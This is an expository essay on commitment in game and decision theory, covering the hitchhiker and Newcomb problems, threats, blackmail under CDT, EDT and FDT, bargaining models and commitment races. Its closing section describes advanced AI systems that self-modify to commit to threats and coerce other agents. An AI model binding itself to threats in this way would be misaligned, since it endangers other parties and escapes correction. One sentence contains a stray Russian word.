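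How much a leader can extract depends on which other outcomes she can bring about. For two-player games in which both players see all earlier moves, Landis and Schwartzbach use an algorithm that works backwards from the end of the game. The leader can make the other player accept an outcome if, at every point where he could deviate from it, she can steer the game towards an outcome he likes less. In the coin game, she can obtain any outcome except the war.

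Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if the equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can make absolute commitments, whatever order they commit in. A game is trivially resilient if all players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium. They compared two escrow schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. Under one, the seller can make a commitment that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive and lose a deposit. The other scheme is resilient. A game that is resilient when several agents can commit remains so when fewer can. Checking for resilience is computationally intractable in general.

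The hitchhiker problem is not resilient either, but the traveller's commitment benefits both sides, since she reaches town and the driver gets his 1,000. Landis and Schwartzbach had earlier found a mixed case, in which people who wanted their transactions included in a blockchain could use commitments to collude, and all of them gained at the expense of the miner who charges for inclusion. In all these models the order of commitment is set in advance, so they don't cover two agents who both try to commit first.

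### How accurate the predictor has to be

Real predictors make mistakes. Let V be the value of the traveller's life, d the price of the lift, and q the probability that the driver predicts her correctly, whether she would pay or refuse. A policy of paying gets her to town with probability q, and a policy of refusing gets her there with probability 1 − q. Judged from the desert, paying is better when

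q(V − d) > (1 − q)V,

which rearranges to

q > V / (2V − d).

With V = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, the driver has to be right just over 50.025% of the time. The required accuracy rises with the price, reaching about 91% when d = 900,000 and approaching 100% as d approaches V.

A single figure for accuracy can mislead if the driver makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose that he takes a share a of those who would pay and a share b of those who would refuse. Paying is then better when

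a / b > V / (V − d),

or about 1.001 with the usual figures. A driver who takes 2% of payers and 1% of refusers gives her ample reason to be a payer, although he leaves nearly everyone behind. A kind driver who takes everybody gives her none.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an artificial agent on the same kind of threshold in Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held 1 dollar and the opaque box held 10 or nothing. The agent compared policies of taking one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a policy is worth

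10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

This increases with p when α is above 0.55 and decreases with p when α is below 0.55. The agent accordingly took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when α was below it.

Infra-Bayesian agents are designed for situations in which they can't assign probabilities to some possibilities, so they rate each policy by its worst case over those possibilities. When an observation rules out some outcomes, they still count the value of those outcomes, so that later choices stay consistent with the original plan. These two features mattered little here, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

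### Agents who can partly read each other

The driver reads the traveller, but she has no need to read him. Gauthier's constrained maximizers have to read each other, and in *Morals by Agreement* he worked out how well they must do so. He called people "translucent" if others can often, but not always, tell what their disposition is. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and define two probabilities:

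- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator and is exploited.

In all other encounters both sides defect. For the two bank robbers, who get 2 years each if both stay silent, 11 if both give evidence, and 1 and 12 if only one does, the expected sentences are

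constrained maximizer: 11 − 9rp + (1 − r)q

straightforward maximizer: 11 − 10rq.

The constrained maximizer serves less time when

p / q > 10/9 + (1 − r) / (9r).

Successful recognition has to be about 1.22 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and about 2.11 times as likely if only a tenth is.

To state the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma, Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Write c for the value of mutual cooperation and n for that of mutual defection. Constraint is then better when

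p / q > (1 − n) / (c − n) + (1 − r)n / [r(c − n)].

As with the driver, the gain depends on a ratio. People who are hard to read can still do well by being constrained, provided they seldom mistake a cheat for a cooperator.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation. He also argued that the model may justify constraint only for a single rational agent who joins a population that simply follows rules. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices.

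### Whether the other side acts on what it sees

These thresholds assume that the other side acts on whatever it reads. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) shows that a leader can lose the benefit of commitment if the follower doesn't. Suppose that the leader in Conitzer's game moves first and the follower receives a signal of her move, "Up" or "Down", which is wrong with a small probability ε. If the follower is certain that she plays Down, he will treat an "Up" signal as an error and play Right whatever he sees. But then she would play Up, which gives her 3 instead of 2. If he is certain that she plays Up, he always plays Left, and Up is indeed her best move. So for any ε above zero, however small, each gets 1 in the only equilibrium without randomizing, the same as if she couldn't commit.

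Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the formulas for a game with the same structure, and they fit this one too. The leader plays Down with probability 1 − ε. Because she occasionally plays Up, an "Up" signal is now as likely to be right as wrong, and the follower is indifferent when he sees one. He then plays Right with probability

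(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε),

which is just low enough that she gains nothing by playing Up more often. After a "Down" signal he always plays Right. Her expected payoff works out at 2 − ε / (1 − 2ε).

| Accuracy of the signal | Chance that the leader plays Down | Chance of Right after an "Up" signal | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.99 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |

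Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that an equilibrium with a high chance of commitment exists when the signal is at least 75% accurate. At that accuracy, Down also starts to beat Up against a follower who trusts the signal, since Down earns 2(1 − ε) and Up earns 1 + 2ε, where ε is the chance that the signal is wrong. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays Down only with probability ε and earns slightly more than 1.

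Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that favours the one with high commitment. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of learning and evolution, and only one of them always led to that equilibrium. Under the others, the commitment could become worthless, and in typical cases that was the only long-run outcome.

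The results of Huck and Müller's experiment favored leaders more. In each version of the game, 20 students played as leaders for five rounds against changing opponents. With 1% noise, the number who chose the commitment act rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Without noise, it started at 15 and ended at 14, which Huck and Müller put down largely to boredom. Five rounds with a few dozen students can't show what happens in the long run, but slight noise did not destroy the leaders' advantage in this experiment.

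Commitment can also lose its value when observing it takes effort or money. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, even a небольшой amount of either makes the payoffs the same as if nobody could observe the leader's action, because a follower who is already sure of that action has no reason to check it. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational and sometimes err. The same reasoning applies to the desert. If every traveller paid and the drivers knew it, a driver who thought he saw a liar would conclude that he had misread her, and if reading faces took any effort, he would not look at all. Travellers could then safely refuse to pay, so drivers have a reason to keep looking only while some travellers might refuse.

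## Refusing threats and making them

When the traveller commits herself to paying, the driver gains as well. A threat, by contrast, benefits the person who makes it and harms the other side. An agent with a predictable policy can receive threats or make them. Others have less reason to threaten her if they know that she never gives in, and more reason to give in to her if they know that she always carries out her threats.

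### Threats and warnings

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) defines a threat as a statement that one will do something if the other side acts in a certain way, although one would plainly prefer not to do it if that happened. In an example from *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 1999), Abigail and Burt want the same job, and Abigail threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for it. Burt is having the affair with Abigail, who has her own reasons for keeping it secret, so carrying out the threat would hurt them both.

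Schelling suggests calling a statement a warning if the speaker would want to do what she says she will do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, because she would normally want to call them if he stayed. If she says that she will shoot him, she is making a threat. A warning gives the hearer true information, and both sides are better off if he acts on it.

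The target of a threat may do better if nobody can reach her. Schelling's example comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. The prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, and Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain. When she declines, he threatens to torture her brother, a threat that is useful to him only because she came.

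A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling argued this against other game theorists, and Slantchev (2014) argues it too in *National Security Strategy*. Slantchev's *Military Threats* argues that a military threat works only if the opponent thinks the threatener is likely enough to fight and finds fighting bad enough compared with making the concession.

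In Schelling's definition of a threat, "prefer" has to refer to outcomes. An updateless agent carries out a failed threat because her policy requires it, so in one sense she prefers to carry it out. But doing so leaves her worse off than holding back would, which is enough to make it a threat.

### Offers and baselines

An offer is conditional too, and the wording does not always distinguish it from a threat. "Pay me 100 and I will leave your fence standing" describes the same choices as "Pay me 100 or I will knock down your fence". Telling an offer from a threat requires a baseline, such as what Ann would have had if Ben had wanted nothing from her. Her fence would have stood, so Ben is threatening her. If he proposes to build her a fence for 100, refusing leaves her no worse off than that baseline, so he is making an offer.

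People can disagree about the baseline. Suppose that Ann and Ben can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Ben proposes to keep 90. Ann's policy is to reject anything below 50, so she turns him down, which costs her 10 and him 90. Her policy so far fits Schelling's definition of a threat. Ann can reply that Ben would have had nothing without her, so she has only declined to do him a favour. But Ben can say the same about his refusal to offer her more than 10. Ben will see her policy as extortion if he believes that the money was his to begin with, and Ann will see his the same way if she believes that an equal split is the natural starting point.

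A resolution to refuse all threats and accept all reasonable offers is therefore ambiguous until the parties agree on a baseline, so two people can both sincerely follow it and still end up with nothing.

It can also be unclear whether carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, and that a member of the mafia may gain respect by doing so. If those gains outweigh his losses, he would want to act anyway, and by Schelling's definition he has only given a warning. The target may not know enough about his other dealings to tell whether he is making a threat or giving a warning.

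### Blackmail under CDT, EDT and an updateless rule

Suppose a blackmailer can make a threat that automatically causes his target harm worth 1,000 unless she pays him 100. He predicts her perfectly and threatens her only if she will pay. One example is Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, which is their Retro Blackmail problem without the chance for the machine to rewrite itself.

A follower of CDT who receives the threat compares losing 100 with losing 1,000, and pays. A follower of EDT also pays, because she already knows that the blackmailer has threatened her, just as the traveller in town already knows that the driver picked her up. The blackmailer foresees this in both cases and makes the threat.

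An updateless agent compares policies. If her policy is to pay, the threatener threatens her and she loses 100. If her policy is to refuse, he leaves her alone and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and would still refuse if he threatened her by mistake, although she would then lose 1,000.

### XOR blackmail

In ordinary blackmail, followers of EDT and CDT act the same way, which may be a mistake. They act differently in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares adapted from a problem by Soares and Fallenstein. Yudkowsky and Soares call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

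An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her 1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter from him. The letter asks for 1,000 and explains that he has sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

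He never errs, and he sends the letter only under those conditions.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses 1,000,000 | Letter; loses 1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses 1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

A follower of EDT who gets the letter pays. Given the letter, she certainly has no termites if she pays and certainly has them if she refuses. Paying is therefore much better news, but it does nothing to protect the house. If p is the probability of termites, a policy of paying costs her an extra 1,000 × (1 − p) on average.

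In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the bad news is a scandal that would cost the agent 150 million, and the researcher demands 100 million. The chance of a scandal is 0.4%. An agent who would refuse expects to lose 0.6 million, and one who would pay expects to lose 100.2 million.

XOR blackmail is not a threat in Schelling's sense, since the predictor does not harm anyone who refuses. He makes money by choosing when to deliver a piece of news. Before the letter arrives, whether a homeowner would pay is independent of whether she has termites. The two are correlated only among people who receive the letter, because he sends it only to payers without termites and refusers with them. An updateless follower of EDT does not condition on the letter, so she refuses.

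A follower of EDT pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already expects to pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares note that self-knowledge therefore does not help EDT here, though its defenders often reply to cases like the smoking lesion that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more from her act.

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose each has termites, has received the letter, and is asked what would have happened if she had decided to pay. The follower of CDT answers that the letter would still have come and she would have lost another 1,000. She is imagining that a predictor who never errs would have been wrong. The follower of FDT answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but that she would still have termites.

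| | Ordinary blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that followers of EDT preserve too many correlations when they imagine acting differently, while followers of CDT preserve too few. Ignoring the link between the act and the prediction is safe in XOR blackmail, because neither affects whether the house has termites. In ordinary blackmail the harm depends on the prediction, so ignoring the link leaves the agent worse off.

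### When a policy of refusal pays

So far the blackmailer has always left refusers alone, but some threateners may not. Let d be the demand and h the harm. Of the people who could threaten the target, a share q are unresponsive, meaning that they threaten her whatever they predict and always carry out the threat if she refuses. The rest threaten her only if they predict that she will pay.

If their predictions are perfect, everyone threatens a target who would pay, and she loses d each time. Only the unresponsive ones threaten a target who would refuse, so she loses q × h on average. Refusal is better when

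q < d / h.

With d = 100 and h = 1,000, refusing is better as long as fewer than one threatener in ten is unresponsive. An updateless agent who thinks the share is higher will pay, so choosing by policy doesn't always lead to refusal.

Now suppose that the responsive threateners predict correctly with probability a. They sometimes threaten a refuser because they expect her to pay, and sometimes leave a payer alone. The average losses are

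refusing: h × [q + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

paying: d × [q + (1 − q)a].

| Share of unresponsive threateners, with a = 0.95 | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69 | 95.1 |
| 5% | 97.5 | 95.25 |

At 95% accuracy, refusal is better only if q is below about 4.8%, down from 10%. Even if every threatener is responsive, refusal is better only when a is above h / (h + d), which is about 91% here. The hitchhiker's driver had to be right only slightly more than half the time, because she risked 1,000 to gain a million, whereas the target who refuses risks 1,000 to save 100.

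As in the hitchhiker case, the two kinds of error are not equally important, and threatening a refuser matters more than passing over a payer. If no threatener is unresponsive, refusing is better when the ratio of the chance that a refuser is threatened to the chance that a payer is threatened is below d/h. A cautious blackmailer who threatens 1% of refusers and 50% of payers therefore gives her good reason to refuse, even though he misses half the people who would have paid him.

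A follower of CDT may also refuse if she expects more threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the incentive that giving in creates for others to make threats as the strongest such effect on the target, and suggests that it may explain why many people feel they should not give in. If paying once would bring more than nine further demands for 100, and refusing would bring none, she does better to refuse and lose 1,000. An updateless agent's choice differs from hers when no further threats will follow.

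### Mixed refusal and disguised threateners

A target may not have to refuse every time. Suppose that carrying out a failed threat costs the blackmailer c, and that he can predict how likely she is to refuse but not what she will do on a given occasion. If she refuses with probability r, he expects to gain (1 − r) × d and to lose r × c. Threatening her is a losing proposition for him when

r > d / (d + c).

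If c is also 100, she only has to refuse slightly more than half the time. She still deters every responsive threatener, and she loses about 550 on average to each unresponsive one instead of 1,000. With perfect prediction, this policy is better than always paying when q is below about 18%. But she has to know roughly what carrying out the threat would cost the threatener. If it would cost him almost nothing, she has to refuse almost every time.

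She could also refuse responsive threateners and pay unresponsive ones, if she can tell them apart. With perfect prediction, this would cost her only q × d. Paying an unresponsive threatener is like swerving to avoid a boulder that nobody rolled down the hill to make her swerve. But responsive threateners would then gain by making themselves unresponsive.

Suppose that a share s of the responsive threateners would do so if they expected her to make this exception, but not if they expected her to refuse everyone. Making the exception costs her

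d × [q + (1 − q)s],

and refusing everyone costs q × h. With q = 0.02, refusing everyone costs 20 and making the exception costs 2 + 98s. Refusing everyone is therefore better if more than about 18% of the responsive threateners would change. Ideally she would pay those who became unresponsive for unrelated reasons and refuse those who did it to make her pay. That requires her to know their history as well as how they behave now.

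### Making threats

The rule that leads an updateless agent to refuse threats can also lead her to make them. If Abigail follows CDT and has no commitment device, her threat is not credible and Burt can ignore it. But if she is updateless and he knows it, he has to take the threat seriously.

Finkelstein compares making such a threat to buying a lottery ticket. The prize is successful deterrence, and the price is the cost of carrying out the threat multiplied by the chance that she will have to. An early formula of Gauthier's, which Finkelstein revives, also allows for the chance that the other side would have done what she wanted anyway. Let L be Abigail's loss if Burt applies, and c the further cost of telling his wife. If he applies with probability p₀ without a threat and p₁ with one, the threat is worth making when

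(p₀ − p₁) × L > p₁ × c.

Suppose that L is 50, c is 200, and Burt would apply with probability 0.8 if she did nothing. The threat is then worth making only if he would defy it less than 16% of the time. If he would defy it 10% of the time, her average loss falls from 40 to 25. But if he defies it and she carries it out, she loses 250, of which 200 comes from exposing an affair she wanted to hide. An updateless agent carries out the threat anyway, although Gauthier came to think that a rational agent would not.

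The harm a threat can do is easy to overlook when the threat usually works. Schelling remarks that a threat large enough to succeed is never carried out, and that a threat is "too large" only if its size makes it less credible. If everyone knows that an agent always follows through, her threats stay credible however large they are. She then has less reason to keep them small, and does more damage when one fails and she carries it out.

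An agent who acts as though she had committed to a threat gives up an ordinary way of limiting the damage if it fails, which is to back out. Schelling notes that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, although they may disagree about how. But an agent's threats are weaker if her opponent can foresee that she would look for a way out. One alternative Schelling suggests is to divide a threat into small steps. A donor who threatens to trim foreign aid a little after each misuse of funds is easier to believe than one who threatens to cut it off completely, and an early failure does less harm to both sides.

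### Whose policy the other side responds to

The target of a threat can commit herself too. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system, time locks on bank vaults, and universities where instructors cannot change a grade after recording it. These make a threat pointless because the target cannot comply. But he adds that if the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Obstinacy helps the target only if she shows it before the threatener commits, and an updateless refuser cannot rely on him to notice in time.

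The following table gives each side two policies, with d = 100, h = 1,000 and c = 100. A committed threatener makes his threat regardless of what he predicts the other side will do, and always follows through. A side whose policy depends on the other's behaviour predicts that behaviour perfectly.

| Threatener's payoff, target's payoff | Target refuses everyone | Target pays only committed threateners |
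|---|---|---|
| Threatener is committed | −100, −1,000 | 100, −100 |
| Threatener threatens only if he predicts payment | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A target should refuse everyone if the threatener will adapt to her policy, because he then leaves her alone. But if she will adapt to his policy, he should commit to carrying out his threat, because she then pays. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Refusing everyone benefits the target only through its effect on what the threatener chooses. If his policy is already fixed, refusing everyone is never better for her than paying only committed threateners, and it can be much worse.

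The updateless rule does not determine whether the target or the threatener adapts to the other. Each follows the policy that is best given their prior beliefs about how the other side responds. A target who thinks threateners adapt will refuse everyone, and a threatener who thinks targets adapt will commit. They can reason equally well and still end up in the top left cell, where he loses 100 and she loses 1,000.

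One might expect two followers of the same theory to avoid this. Suppose an agent chose one policy for both roles, expecting to face a copy of herself and to be the threatener half the time. A successful threat would only move 100 from one copy to the other, so the average gain would be zero. A failed threat would leave each copy 550 worse off on average. She would therefore do best never to make threats.

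However, this assumes that she treats the two roles as one decision. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a guard and an inmate who both follow FDT and would do better if both cooperated. When the guard imagines her procedure giving a different output, she holds the inmate's choice fixed, because the inmate's situation is a different input to the procedure. Each treats the other's choice as independent, so both defect. A threatener and a target also face different inputs, so the fact that both follow FDT does not by itself connect their choices. They could avoid this by following a policy of cooperating in either role, but each would need a reason to adopt it that they could expect the other to share.

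### Refusing every threat

Some defenders of updateless decision theories go further and hold that a sufficiently good reasoner refuses all threats. Their best argument is that q depends on how targets respond to threats. People make threats that risk a loss to themselves because they expect some targets to give in. If all targets refused, a threatener would gain nothing by committing himself, and the only threats left would come from people who were mistaken or who would have done the harm anyway. Giving in to committed threateners would undermine this by rewarding them for becoming committed. On this argument, a target who refuses and suffers the harm is unlucky, but her policy protects her and others like her from many more threats.

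The argument for refusing threats is strong when threateners study their targets before deciding whether to commit. It is also strong when threateners know that many targets share a policy of refusal, because they then can't expect to find an easier victim. But a threatener can use the same reasoning to justify always following through. Targets refuse because they expect some threateners to back down. If every threatener followed through, refusal would bring only harm, and targets would have no reason to refuse. Each side can see that its policy works if the other side responds to it.

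DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes a similar objection to the proposal that advanced AI systems should each commit to a fair demand when bargaining and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. This works if the other side chooses its best response. But an agent who adopts the policy deliberately doesn't adapt to the other side's demands, to avoid being exploited, and the other side may not adapt for the same reason.

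The proposal would also work if nearly all capable agents adopted it, but DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect that. Agents may have to make important commitments before they become very good reasoners. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or attend to different evidence about each other. There is also no single best way to bargain that they would all discover, because what works depends on whom an agent expects to meet. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the claim that these arguments establish that they will.

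The size of the harm also matters. If h is 1,000,000 and the demand is still 100, refusing is better only if fewer than one threatener in 10,000 is unresponsive. Even if all threateners are responsive, they would have to predict her correctly more than 99.99% of the time for refusing to be better. An updateless agent has to estimate these quantities from her prior, and for the most destructive threats a small error can reverse what she should do. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something less harmful, are one attempt to avoid the choice between paying and refusing.

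## When both sides are committed: Chicken, incompatible demands and commitment races

When a committed threatener meets a target who never gives in, both lose. The same can happen whenever two agents commit without knowing what the other has done. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to play Chicken, and each can first commit to daring without seeing whether the other does. If only one commits, the other finds out and yields. If neither commits, assume both yield.

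| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben does not commit | Ben commits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not commit | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Ann commits | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken, so giving both players the power to commit only moves the game one stage earlier, with "commit" in place of "dare". Two updateless agents are in this position even without commitment devices.

Let p be the probability Ann assigns to Ben committing. If she commits, she expects −10p. If she doesn't, she expects −0.5 − 0.5p. Committing is better when p is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. As in ordinary Chicken, each player commits with that same probability in the mixed equilibrium, so they crash in only one of every 361 plays on average. Agents with accurate beliefs about each other therefore lose little by being able to commit.

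Now suppose that each agent thinks the other has only a 4% chance of committing. Each expects −0.4 from committing and −0.52 from holding back, so both commit and both get −10. If each had put the chance at 6%, both would have held back and got −0.5. The agents choose correctly by their own estimates in both cases, but the first pair crash because each underestimates the chance that the other will commit.

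A worse crash makes agents more careful, but it doesn't rule out this mistake. If each agent loses C in a crash, committing is better when p, the chance that the other agent commits, is below 1/(2C − 1). When C is 1,000, Ann commits only if she thinks the chance that Ben commits is below 1 in 1,999. If Ben is just as confident that Ann won't commit, they both commit, crash and lose 1,000 each.

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents with extreme enough preferences or priors can find conflict worth risking beforehand, even though it may leave everyone worse off afterwards. DiGiovanni also distinguishes bargaining from collective action problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players could agree on the outcome to aim for. In Chicken, the players prefer different Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody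 can do better without someone else doing worse, so agents who have learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma may still crash.

### Commitments that may fail

Bargainers can usually choose how much to demand, rather than only whether to dare or yield, and their commitments don't always hold. Economists study such cases using a game in which two people divide a pie of size 1. In the simplest version, which John Nash described in 1953, both name a share at the same time. They get what they asked for if the pie is big enough, and nothing if it isn't. Any two demands that exactly use up the pie form an equilibrium, as Crawford (2013) explains in *Behavioural Economics*, because neither player can gain by asking for less, and asking for more would leave her with nothing. Even if the players know everything about each other's preferences, they may not know which equilibrium to expect.

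Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal model of Schelling's idea that bargainers try to commit themselves. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each then decides whether to stick to her own or accept the other's offer. Backing down may carry a penalty, and neither bargainer knows the size of her own until after she has made her demand.

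*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) analyses a close variant in which a bargainer who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole pie. A bargainer facing the larger loss has to stick to her demand, so the probability of that loss, q, is also the probability that she is truly committed. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which both bargainers get nothing with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

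A short calculation shows why commitments that usually fail make moderation hard to sustain. Suppose that Ann and Ben have each committed to half the pie, and that they would split it equally if both commitments failed. Ann considers demanding all of it instead. She gets everything if her commitment holds and Ben's fails, half if hers fails, and nothing if both hold. On average this is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)/2,

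which is more than one half exactly when q is below one half. Ben can make the same calculation.

In a 2008 model by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each bargainer has a commitment device that works with a fixed probability q. If it fails, she has to back down. Trying to commit has a small cost. According to Dutta, both bargainers demand the whole pie, and they end in conflict whenever both devices work. Ignoring that cost, each gets (1 − q²)/2 on average.

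| Chance that a commitment holds | Chance of conflict | Average share for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.495 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.095 |

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, note that a small cost of committing can make an impasse considerably more likely. The cost destroys moderate agreements. If Ben has committed to half, Ann gets half whether or not she commits to it too, so she stays uncommitted to save the cost. But if she is uncommitted, Ben does better to demand everything.

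If commitments never fail, the 2008 model has three outcomes. In two of them, one side commits and takes the whole pie. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, conflict is very likely. For example, if committing to demand everything reduces a side's payoff by 0.01, each side commits with probability 0.98, so they clash about 96% of the time. Clashes are this frequent because a side that concedes the whole pie gets nothing, so it loses only 0.01 more by fighting. They were far rarer in Chicken, where a player lost only 1 by yielding and 10 in a crash.

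The 2008 model therefore leaves out a reason for restraint: an opponent finds it easier to concede when he still gets something. Dutta's model includes it. The cost of backing down can range from zero to more than the value of the pie, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. A greedier demand makes the other side more likely to stand firm. Disagreement never occurs if both sides face the same uncertain cost, and if their costs are independent, it can occur only when low costs are common enough.

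Dutta's example is the dispute over an anti-corruption bill in India, in which the activist Anna Hazare and the government publicly made incompatible demands. Neither could know in advance how much support it would lose by backing down. Hazare turned out to have an unprecedented following, so he would have lost a great deal of support by backing down and the government less, and the government gave way. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a later model by Dutta in which the power to commit again depends on the demands, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once.

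Even very weak commitments can affect the terms of an agreement. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* starts from the Greek debt talks of 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour law, but in July he accepted terms that crossed almost all of his "red lines". In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it, and each attempt has a small chance of succeeding. The other side sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If both attempts fail and both sides are willing to compromise, they settle on a price between the two proposals. Either side can therefore gain by exaggerating its proposal, even when nobody expects the commitment to hold.

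Each side can exaggerate its demand only slightly. Suppose that two people with equal bargaining skill divide 10, each demands 5.1, and each commitment holds 2% of the time. If a free bargainer insists on 5.1 instead of settling for 5, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.98 and loses 4.9 with probability 0.02, so she breaks even. If the demands were higher, both bargainers would do better to insist. In the model, the two sides therefore make slightly incompatible proposals and nearly always compromise. As the chance of being committed shrinks to zero, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. A bargainer whose commitments hold more often than the other's gets a larger share.

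Temporary commitments can cause delay instead of permanent conflict. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that start out committed to incompatible offers and agree once one commitment has decayed. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms are.

With three or more parties, the outcome depends heavily on how many of them must agree. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, each party can try in every round to commit to a minimum share, but each attempt may fail. A randomly chosen party then makes a proposal. If everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium with delay, in which each party makes the most aggressive commitment and hopes that everyone else's fails. If commitments succeed rarely enough, every equilibrium is wasteful, and adding parties makes the problem worse.

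Letting even one party be outvoted removes the delay. The proposer then leaves out whoever demands most, so the parties compete to ask for less. Miettinen and Vanberg's results cover equilibria in which the parties don't condition their behaviour on earlier rounds, and the results assume that commitments last only one round. Two people dividing a pie always need unanimity, and neither can turn to a partner who demands less.

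### Commitment races

All these models fix in advance when the bargainers may commit. If bargainers can choose when to commit, each has a reason to do it early. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes the result as a danger for advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. It concerns agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, and who don't care whether someone else has deliberately made their options bad. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone they think will give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

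Which agent counts as "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it decides, so it need not be the one that acts earlier. Suppose that Ben decides on Monday whether to commit. He correctly predicts that on Tuesday Ann will commit to daring without considering him at all, so he decides to yield. Ann is effectively the leader, even though she commits a day after Ben decides, because only Ben took the other's decision into account.

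Learning about the other side can therefore weaken an agent's position. Ben has a reason to bind himself to dare if he knows that Ann will find out whether he has done so, but binding himself gains him nothing if he knows that she can't find out. Thinking can weaken an agent's position in the same way, since an agent that reasons long enough about game theory may work out what others have committed to and then adapt to it.

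Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game by taking the larger share. Both gain by waiting, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents in a commitment race would benefit from learning more before they commit, yet each gains by committing sooner. An agent that becomes updateless makes a great many commitments at once, so it has an incentive to do this early, before it has worked out their consequences.

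People get into such races too, but they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. An AI system might bind itself by changing its code, and others might be able to verify the change. The system might also be harder to retaliate against than a human bully. Kokotajlo doesn't think disastrous commitments are the likely default, and is unsure how big the problem is.

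One reply is that a capable agent would foresee the bad outcome and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes agents to commit before they are as capable as they could be. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* denies that superintelligent systems need to hurry. It argues that an agent has only two deadlines and that neither is urgent. The agent must decide before it reads the others' commitments by simulating them, and before its own deliberation becomes too long for them to simulate.

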